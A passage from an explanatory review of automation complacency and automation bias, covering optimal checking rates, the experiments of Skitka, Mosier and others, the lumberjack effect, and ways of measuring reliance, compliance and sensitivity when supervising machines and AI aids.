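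Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits their account, because experts have usually spent more hours with the machine working properly, and that experience makes people check less. Practice may make the manual tasks easier, but it does not by itself make the gauges more rewarding to look at.

They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A person told to stay alert may start a shift intending to do so, but the instruction doesn't stop other tasks from competing for their attention an hour later, and each uneventful minute makes staying alert seem less necessary.

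### How often a sensible person would check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". As quoted by Aerossurance, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. They also argued that someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person was checking less often than an optimal monitor would.

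That standard can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose that each check costs *c*, in effort and in time taken from other work. Failures arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, and an undetected failure costs *k* per unit of time until somebody finds it. A person who checks at regular intervals of length *T* spends *c*/*T* per unit of time on checking. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 on average before the next check reveals it. Therefore

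Cost per unit of time = c/T + λ·k·T/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *T*, −c/T² + λk/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(kλ))

At the checking interval that minimizes total loss, a person loses as much through checking as through detecting failures late. The best checking frequency is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a failure rate 100 times lower justifies checking a tenth as often.

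With made-up numbers, let a check cost 1 unit and an undetected failure cost 200 units an hour:

| Average time between failures | Best interval between checks | Average time a failure goes unnoticed | Average loss per failure | Total cost per hour, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 316 | 0.63 |
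| 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The most reliable machine costs by far the least to run. But when it fails, the failure goes unnoticed for ten times as long as on the least reliable machine and does ten times the damage, even though the operator is following the best possible schedule for checking it. An investigator would find that the fault was visible for five hours and that the operator had not looked, but could not tell from that record whether the operator was negligent or had followed the best schedule.

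The formula assumes that a check always reveals a failure and that finding it ends the loss. If a check reveals only 70% of the failures present, the expected delay rises and the best interval in the first row falls from an hour to about 44 minutes. People who know that they sometimes look without seeing should therefore look more often, but the attentional account does not predict that they will.

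### When a failure has a deadline

Losses do not always mount steadily. The driver in San Antonio had a few seconds in which braking would have helped, and after that no check was of any use. Suppose a failure can be put right at no cost within a time budget *B*, and otherwise causes a single loss *L*. Checking once every *B* catches every failure. With a longer interval, a check falls within the window only a fraction *B*/*T* of the time, so

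Cost per unit of time = c/T + λ·L·(1 − B/T) = λL + (c − λBL)/T

If *λBL* is greater than *c*, the last term is negative, and the person should check once every *B*, which is just often enough to catch everything. If *λBL* is smaller than *c*, the last term is positive and shrinks as the interval grows, so the best policy is never to check. As the machine improves, the best rate of checking therefore stays at once every *B* until *λBL* falls below *c*, then drops to zero.

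If a fatal crash causes a loss of 10 million dollars, and a driver who watches the road can prevent every crash the car would otherwise cause, the value of watching depends on how often the car would crash. At one fatal crash every 1,000 hours, watching is worth 10,000 dollars an hour. At one every 100,000 hours, it is worth 100 dollars an hour, which is still a good reason to watch. At one every 10 million hours, it is worth one dollar an hour, and many people would rather look at something else, even though they would then miss every failure that occurs.

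*Counting the Bandages* (2026) finds a similar threshold for a worker who checks finished output from an AI model. The worker searches for a defect until the chance that one remains is too small to justify searching further. As long as the model's error rate is above this threshold, improving the model saves checking time, but just as many defects get through. Quality improves only once the error rate is below the threshold, and by then the worker has stopped checking altogether.

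These calculations also depend on who bears the loss. An operator who suffers little from a failure will rationally check less than the public would want. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which generalises a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025), examines how to pay people to keep checking. A worker can submit the machine's output unchanged or make an effort that raises the chance of catching an error. If pay depends only on whether the final output is correct, the effort earns the worker something only in the rare cases where the machine was wrong. When the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the bonus for a correct result has to be about a hundred times larger to motivate the same effort. The employer also pays that bonus on nearly every task, since the machine's output was nearly always correct already. As the error rate approaches zero, the cost of maintaining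 any checking grows without limit.

### Telling neglect from good sense

Engineering models of supervision have long assumed that people look where information is most valuable relative to the effort of getting it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some theorists therefore regard reduced monitoring of reliable automation as adaptive. Reduced monitoring alone does not count as complacency under the definition in common use. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a study that developed a questionnaire on the subject, definitions generally require both monitoring below some normative rate and a resulting failure of performance. Researchers have often measured only performance, by counting missed failures or slow responses, which cannot establish complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

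One attempt to supply the missing rate is *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which computes the optimal way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best sampling strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability. That conflicts with the square-root rule but resembles the result for failures with a deadline, where the time available determines the interval between checks, provided checking is worthwhile at all.

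When the model was applied to earlier experimental data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they should have. That supports the charge of complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should make it worse. The pattern looks more like people learning an unfamiliar job. This seems to conflict with the 1993 result, in which the harm appeared only after about 20 minutes. The two are not strictly incompatible, because the model scores the whole strategy, and a person could handle the tasks better overall while still missing failures on one of them.

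In the 2019 experiment, 96 people each watched three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. If the displays were otherwise alike, the square-root rule implies that people should have checked the worst about two and a half times as often as the best, because it failed six times as often. Instead they spread their attention roughly equally, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability. They watched the best display too much relative to the worst, which is the opposite of what complacency would predict. Perhaps people need longer than one session to learn which displays need more attention.

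An optimal monitor also needs to know the failure rate, which people can only estimate from experience. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Nobody could measure such a rate from personal experience. Even a machine that fails once every 100 hours on average has about a 5% chance of running for 300 hours without a failure. If that is the true rate, someone who takes those 300 hours as proof of one failure in 10,000 hours will check a tenth as often as they should. They will have misjudged the machine's reliability, not how to divide their attention given that estimate. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), whether a more capable system improves the joint result of AI-assisted work depends partly on how workers misjudge its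 capability when they choose how much effort to make.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, proposed dropping the word "complacency" for a similar reason and asking instead whether a person failed to perceive a risk, or perceived it and found it acceptable. Better information may help someone who is wrong about the failure rate, but it will not change the behaviour of someone who is right about it and has little to lose. For that person, the employer has to change the consequences of missing a failure or the effort of checking.

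Moray and Inagaki's objection is strong against investigators who infer complacency from an accident, but it does not explain away the laboratory effect. An optimal monitor may check a steady machine less than an erratic one, but would have no reason to look at a gauge without registering the reading, or to trust the machine more after missing an error. The harm from a rare and severe failure is the same whether the person who missed it was neglectful or sensibly busy with something else, so a designer who counts on human checking has to expect both kinds of miss.

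### After the first failure

People usually handle a machine's first failure worse than later ones, which human-factors researchers call the first-failure effect. Experiments with many failures are therefore a poor guide to how people respond when real equipment fails, because only the first failure surprises each participant. The effect also raises the question of how long the improvement lasts.

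After a failure, a rational monitor would check moderately more often and continue to do so for a long time. Suppose the machine has run for 300 hours without a failure. A simple Bayesian estimate with no prior information puts the failure rate at about one in 300 hours, and a failure then doubles that estimate. By the square-root rule, the monitor should check about 40% more often. The estimate would take another 300 hours without a failure to return to one in 300.

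In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied much briefer supervision, in which programmers oversaw an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that failed the supplied checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. People caught about two in five of the silent defects, whether or not they had already seen the visible failure in that round.

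People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single good result seems to have been enough to undo the failure's effect on checking. By a standard rule of thumb for estimating from few cases, the chance that the agent's next output is faulty is two in three after one failure, and still one in two after a failure and a success. The fall in detection from 50% to 9% is too steep to be explained by that change, and looks more like the failure had only briefly recaptured people's attention. However, the 9% figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, with detection ranging from 8% on one to 75% on another. The gap remained statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

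The programmers were usually confident even when they missed a silent defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases for which they gave a rating. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

A larger change came after the experimenters showed people the results for their first three solutions. Detection of silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Unlike a failed check, these results could show programmers the errors they had let through, which people who miss failures don't normally find out about. Practice may explain part of the rise, since every participant saw the results and there was no comparison group.

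## Automation bias and the cost of more automation when it fails

People who check a machine less are more exposed to its mistakes. They may miss a problem that the machine overlooks (an omission error) or follow a recommendation that is wrong (a commission error). Psychologists demonstrated both errors in the 1990s, mainly with systems that gave advice and left people to act on it. It is less certain how far the results apply to machines that act on their own.

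### Students, pilots and a fallible aid

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulation. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges left their safe range. For half of the students, an aid announced each event and told them what to press.

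The students faced 100 events in about 67 minutes. The aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student who checked it only occasionally could miss the event.

| Events | Average number handled correctly with the aid | Without the aid |
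|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | About 6 (inferred from the totals) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall than those without it, because the aid was usually right.

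The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Telling them the true figure would, if anything, have raised their trust. Their errors were more closely related to how they saw their own job. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they said so only afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

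Professional pilots made similar errors in more realistic conditions. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

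Some pilots also remembered seeing signs that they would have expected but that had not appeared. This is a problem for accident investigators, because a pilot may sincerely report having checked a warning when nothing else supported it.

### Why people follow wrong advice

A person may follow a computer's wrong instruction because they didn't look at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that stated what each source showed and how reliable it was. In one scenario, 70 students had to choose which of two engines to shut down when the computer and the gauges disagreed about which was failing. They mostly followed the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no clear preference for the computer.

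Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look for other evidence. If so, the attentional account of complacency also explains much of automation bias. But the students read the scenarios at leisure, which is far easier than flying a simulator, and they did not have to find any information themselves.

Another 61 students imagined running a nuclear plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated the need for an emergency shutdown, while the other showed nothing wrong. They chose to shut down about two-thirds of the time, regardless of which source indicated the need. Most automated aids recommend doing something, so some apparent deference to computers may be a preference for action.

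### Accountability, training and a second crew member

Airlines have long relied on a second pilot to catch the first one's mistakes. Skitka tested this safeguard with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other watched the same displays and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, people missed about 31% of the events that the automated aid failed to announce, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, so the members of a pair were evidently not independent. They may have relied on each other to watch the displays, or both may have relied on the aid.

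The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed 64% of the wrong ones. Students told that they *must* check every instruction followed 55%, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who were also taught what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them followed 43%. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction made no difference.

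None of the training reduced omission errors, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in their 2000 work on crews. A wrong instruction probably reminds trained people of their training. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to remember it, so they would have to check constantly.

In the study of pilots, making them answer for their performance had no significant effect on it. When Mosier and colleagues went back over the data, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable. Even if feeling accountable does reduce errors, the experiment gives little reason to think that airlines can produce that feeling by making pilots answer for their performance.

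### When the machine acts without being told

In these experiments, a wrong recommendation had no effect until someone acted on it. The students had to press a button, and the pilots had to shut down the engine themselves. Under management by exception, the machine carries out its wrong decision unless the person intervenes, so the person makes a commission error by doing nothing.

The 65% figure therefore can't serve as the chance that a wrong automatic action goes through. People who follow advice have at least noticed it, and they can reconsider before they press the button. Someone supervising a machine that acts by default may not know that it has chosen an action.

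The laboratory error that best matches a real case depends on whether the machine shows what it is about to do. The Patriot crews of 2003 could see what the computer was about to do, so their situation resembled that of a student reading a wrong instruction. BlueCruise gave its driver no sign that it was going to hit the Honda, so his situation was closer to that of the students when the aid stayed silent. Training did not reduce the students' errors of that kind.

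The rates themselves do not carry over to either case. The aid made a mistake every five or six minutes, and students lost nothing if they missed one. People probably check real equipment less because it fails far less often, but a real engine fire or an approaching lorry is also harder to overlook than a pointer in a red zone.

The preference for action might even help when the machine acts by default. With an advisory system, taking action usually means following the computer's recommendation, but when the machine is already acting, it means stopping the machine. A person who sees that the gauges are inconsistent with what the machine is doing may therefore be readier to intervene. None of these experiments tested this, and the preference could help only people who were watching the gauges.

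### More automation and harder failures

A machine that selects and carries out its own actions also changes what the person has to think about. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions themselves, and the delay was associated with poor situation awareness. The results depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working, and intermediate levels of automation seemed to preserve awareness best.

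Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out how the facts affect the choice, while someone watching a computer choose can read the same facts without working that out. In the attentional account, by contrast, people miss failures because they are busy with something else. If Endsley and Kiris are right, even a supervisor who has no other task and is looking at the right display might be unprepared to take over.

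If passivity is the problem, it should get worse as the machine does more. Testing this requires ranking systems by degree of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms as an example. An alarm that names the problem is more automated than a general warning light, and one that also recommends a response is more automated still.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments of this kind. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if a result rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if it shows no consistent direction.

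| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The results for workload and situation awareness vary considerably between experiments, which the averages don't show. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of those two was Endsley's follow-up with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which people also reported more workload as automation increased.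 *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload in driving as mixed, with some studies showing about as much as in manual driving.

The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the degree of automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people keep the situation in mind when they choose actions themselves. A car that steers itself and a missile system that fires unless stopped are both well past this boundary.

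However, the −0.90 figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the same three researchers, because the other four did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. The general trade-off has much broader support than the claim about where it becomes severe.

Rank correlations also give the direction of a trade-off without its size, so they can't show whether an extra step of automation is worth having. Skitka's first experiment allows a rough estimate for one aid. For each event the aid got right, it raised the chance of a correct response by about 0.13. For each event it got wrong, it lowered that chance by about 0.52. If *q* is the share of events that it gets wrong, the aid improves the total when

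(1 − q)·0.13 > q·0.52

This holds as long as *q* is below about 20%. The aid in the experiment got 12% wrong, which is why students did better with it. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that people would not check a worse aid more carefully. At 12%, the benefit disappears if errors on events the aid mishandles are about 1.8 times as harmful as other errors. In a cockpit or a power station, they could easily be far more harmful than that.

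### Does it happen in real control rooms?

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results held for professionals running complex plants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they traced their disillusionment through control-room studies going back to 1997, many of them at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

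Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The operators tested a pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. At one point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than crews with less, and they scored better on the experiment's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

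Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the software that supported the operators kept working. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when the automation fails.

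They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say which readings mattered at a given moment, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' ratings of their own performance did point to more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews per condition were too few. When each of eight crews is compared with itself, the chance of detecting a change reaches 80% only if the average change is somewhat larger than the standard deviation of the changes. The study could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance.

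The objection about the valve is hard to answer, so the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about broken automation. But Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect occurs in control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can predict performance in a power station by scaling up a laboratory task. If they are right, more experiments with students would not help. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine are some evidence against such a sharp division, at least for commission errors, because they were professionals working with realistic displays.

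*Impact of Automation* (Balfe, 2015) compared several levels of automation in railway signalling under normal and disrupted conditions. Reported workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. But a disruption to the trains, like a stuck valve, is a problem in the process being controlled, not a failure of the automation. These results would fit with the laboratory results if more automation helps people handle problems in the process but hinders them when the automation itself fails.

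That distinction is difficult to maintain outside an experiment. The stopped Honda in San Antonio was a road hazard that a working system might have helped with, but the car's failure to detect it was also an automation failure. In 2024, Jamieson and Skraaning examined what counts as an automation failure, using airline accidents to show how complex such failures are. Critics answered that the earlier nuclear study was still too flawed to count against the lumberjack effect.

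Better evidence is hard to get because experienced operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has run three large experiments on whether novices can stand in for experts on common control-room tasks. Using novices would let researchers test enough people to detect moderate effects, but this is the kind of substitute that Jamieson and Skraaning doubt.

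### AI decision aids

Research on AI has also found commission errors among experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong recommendations made the radiologists significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

A failure to look does not easily explain this result, because the radiologists had the image in front of them. A faint shadow on a mammogram needs more interpretation than a gauge in a red zone, and a suggestion can influence how a person sees the shadow. Skitka's scenarios may have shown no bias towards the computer partly because they stated the evidence so plainly. When the evidence is ambiguous, making someone examine it may not be enough to protect them from a wrong suggestion.

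*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) extends the idea of automation bias to whole organisations. One example is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. The software was not AI, but those in charge preferred to believe in hundreds of thefts rather than a software fault. They had years to check, so neither workload nor a brief lapse of attention explains their mistake, and training investigators to look at the screen more often would not have fixed it. Alberdi (2009) had already warned that words like "over-reliance" cover several different mechanisms and lead people to prescribe training or new procedures, which do not address all of them.

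Kahn and colleagues also compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based combat system that can also engage targets automatically. The Army's training and procedures favoured trusting the machine, while the Navy's favoured human judgement. Because these are case studies of accidents, they can't show which policy leads to fewer accidents. But in the Aegis case, bias against the automation caused the harm, and teaching Patriot crews to distrust their system would have exposed them to the same error.

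## How reliance and complacency are measured

In most experiments on complacency, researchers count the automation failures that people miss. Researchers also log how often people take over from a machine, track where they look, record their heartbeat and ask how much they trust it. These measures often give conflicting results because each covers only part of what a supervisor does. For example, a person may leave a machine on but watch it closely, or look away from it despite distrusting it.

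### Use and intervention

When people can choose whether to use automation, a computer can log the share of time it is on, who switched it on and how often the person overrides it. These logs capture every decision without interrupting the task. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the field's methods, treats intervention as the opposite of reliance and a sign of distrust.

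People also use automation for reasons that have little to do with trust. A busy person may leave it on because they have no attention to spare, and Kohn and colleagues note that people tend to depend more on themselves when the risk is high. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once, which automation could take over. The aviators handed over tasks that needed constant adjustment more readily than the others, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. Neither of two trust questionnaires predicted what they did. Reliance in this study was the share of time the automation was on, including any time the aviators spent checking it.

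A low intervention rate is especially easy to misread. Suppose a machine takes 100 actions and its supervisor stops two. Perhaps only two were wrong and the supervisor caught both. Or perhaps 20 were wrong and the supervisor caught one in ten. If the supervisor never stops a right action, then

Intervention rate = share of actions that are wrong × share of wrong actions stopped

If an automated system gets 2% of its actions wrong and its supervisor stops all of those, the intervention rate is 2%. The rate is also 2% if the system gets 20% wrong and the supervisor stops only a tenth of those, but then 18 wrong actions in every 100 get through, compared with none in the first case. A better machine and a less attentive supervisor both lower the rate, so a company that sees interventions fall over a year can't tell from the log which has changed.

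To find out whether a supervisor was right to let actions pass, someone has to establish independently which actions were right. If a supervisor let 98 actions pass and 18 of them were wrong, inspecting a random 20 would turn up at least one error 99% of the time. The inspector must be able to recognise an error afterwards, and has to inspect far more actions when errors are rare.

### Sensitivity and bias

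Once the errors are known, signal detection theory can separate how well people recognise them from how ready they are to intervene. The theory began as a way to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise. For a supervisor, the signal is a wrong action by the machine. Stopping a wrong action is a hit, and stopping a right one is a false alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, give the standard formulas:

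Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell wrong actions from right ones. The value of *c* is positive when the person is reluctant to intervene and negative when they intervene readily.

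Here are four invented supervisors, each overseeing 100 machine actions, of which 20 are wrong:

| Supervisor | Wrong actions stopped | Wrong actions let through (overreliance) | Right actions stopped (underreliance) | Right actions left alone (appropriate reliance) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Reluctant | 12 | 8 | 3 | 77 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Quick to intervene | 19 | 1 | 24 | 56 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
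| Guessing | 3 | 17 | 12 | 68 | 0 | 1.0 |

The reluctant supervisor and the guesser both intervene 15 times, but the reluctant supervisor stops four times as many wrong actions. The first three supervisors recognise errors about equally well and differ mainly in how much evidence they want before they act. Training them to spot errors would do little to change how much evidence they want, but changing what they lose by intervening needlessly might.

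Counting correct decisions is also misleading. The supervisor who is quick to intervene makes 75 correct decisions out of 100, while someone who is asleep makes 80, because 80 of the actions were right. Which supervisor is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Of the three who can recognise errors, the reluctant one does best if letting a wrong action through is less than 1.25 times as harmful as stopping a right one. The balanced one does best if it is between 1.25 and about 5.3 times as harmful, and the one who is quick to intervene does best if it is more harmful than that.

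The table classifies outcomes rather than people, because even an optimal monitor misses some errors. A low *d′* can also have more than one cause. A supervisor who never looks at the display may get the same score as one who studies it without understanding it.

### Reliance and compliance

People can respond well to a machine's alarms and badly to its silence, or the reverse. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* describes an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They only partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, and kept responding to uninformative ones throughout. The results gave some indication that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer developed this idea into the distinction between compliance (acting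 on an alarm) and reliance (staying passive while there is none).

Misses mainly weaken reliance, because people have reason to keep checking for themselves if a system often fails to warn them. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites an experiment in which people whose aid missed many targets glanced more often at the automated task while the aid was silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, so people respond to alerts late or not at all.

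A lower alarm threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, which outnumber the true ones when the hazard is rare. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 99% of dangerous cases and sounds in only 1% of safe ones, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Someone who checks before acting on such an alarm may be behaving sensibly, even if their compliance score is poor. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the neglect of automation "disuse" and overreliance on it "misuse". They blame much disuse on designers who set thresholds without considering how rare the hazard is.

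The two responses aren't perfectly separate. In experiments with a simulated industrial process, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. A driver annoyed by false alarms might similarly come to doubt that the system's silence means there is no hazard. False alarms also don't always reduce compliance. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found about the same compliance whatever the rate of false alarms. In that paper's second experiment, drivers ignored the warnings at both the higher and the lower reliability.

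Compliance and reliance are usually scored as percentages. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) scores compliance as the share of bags flagged by an aid that the screener also rejects, and reliance as the share of unflagged bags that the screener passes. But agreement doesn't show that the aid influenced the screener. If each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of the bags contain a target, a screener who ignores the aid will still agree with it 82% of the time and so appear highly compliant.

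Wiczorek and Meyer avoid this by first measuring how people decide without the aid. They score reliance as the rise in a person's *c* when the aid indicates that all is well, and compliance as the fall in *c* when it raises an alarm. Someone who ignores the aid scores about zero on both. Eighty students sorted faulty products from sound ones, first unaided and then with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers set the task's difficulty so that a typical student's sensitivity would fall between those of the two aids. Students relied too little on the better aid and used the worse one, which they should have ignored. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right improved only their use of the better aid.

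Reliance and compliance scores both describe behaviour without explaining it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* counts this as an advantage because researchers can observe an action but have to infer an attitude. Most of the time, only reliance applies to a car that steers itself without raising alarms. Compliance becomes relevant when the car asks the driver to take over.

### Planted failures

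Experimenters can make the automation fail on purpose and record whether people notice and how long they take. The 1993 experiments on complacency used this method. The experimenter knows exactly when the failure began, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the machine was wrong. Missed failures also matter in themselves, unlike glances away, which may be harmless.

The detection rate doesn't show why someone missed a failure. They may not have looked, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have noticed the failure and waited to see whether the machine would recover. Average response time can improve when a group does worse, because it leaves out people who never respond. If eight of ten people respond to a failure after 4 seconds and two after 12, the average is 5.6 seconds. If those two never respond, the average falls to 4 seconds. Researchers therefore have to report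 misses alongside response times, or use statistical methods that count missing responses as longer than the time allowed.

Response time is also hard to interpret as a sign of trust. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers treat quick acceptance of a recommendation as a sign of trust, but they also treat a slow response to a problem in the machine's share of the task as one, reasoning that the person was unprepared to step in. Each interpretation is plausible in its own setting, but the evidence that trust slows responses is mixed. Studies of drivers also measure how well drivers regain control, because a fast swerve may be worse than a slower, smoother response.

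### Checking and eye movements

Complacency concerns what people do before a failure, so the most direct way to measure it is to record their checking. In some experiments, people must click to open the raw data behind a recommendation, and the software logs each click. Researchers compare the data people opened with the data they needed to verify the recommendation, or compare how often people checked with an optimal rate. Someone who opens three of the five readings needed to confirm a diagnosis scores 60%, even if the diagnosis is right. The score therefore depends less on luck than the number of missed failures does.

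The score is only as valid as the standard used to calculate it. Having to click also changes the task. Kohn and colleagues describe experimenters adding an artificial penalty for checking, such as 30 seconds, to imitate the time checking takes in real work. A different penalty would presumably change how often people checked.

Eye tracking records checks that people make by looking, without clicking anything. Cameras are used to estimate where a person is looking, and software divides the record into glances at the road, the instruments or elsewhere. Driving researchers often report the share of time spent looking at the road, the longest glance away, and the number of glances away longer than two seconds, the time a car at 75 mph takes to travel about 67 metres.

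These figures can rank drivers differently. Suppose two drivers each look away for 18 seconds in a minute, so both have their eyes on the road 70% of the time. One looks away 18 times for one second each, and the other three times for six seconds each. If a hazard appears at a random moment and the driver has to see it within three seconds, the first driver always looks back in time. The second is too late if the hazard appears in the first half of any of the long glances, which is 9 of the 60 seconds, or 15% of the time. The drivers differ in their longest glance but not in their share of time with eyes on the road. However, a single unusual moment can determine the longest glance for a whole trip.

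Even a perfect record of eye movements doesn't show what a person has taken in. People who look less at an automated task don't always trust the automation more, either. Patton cites a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked less at the automated task when their workload rose, although their trust in the automation had fallen. They may not have had time to look.

### Physiological signals and awareness probes

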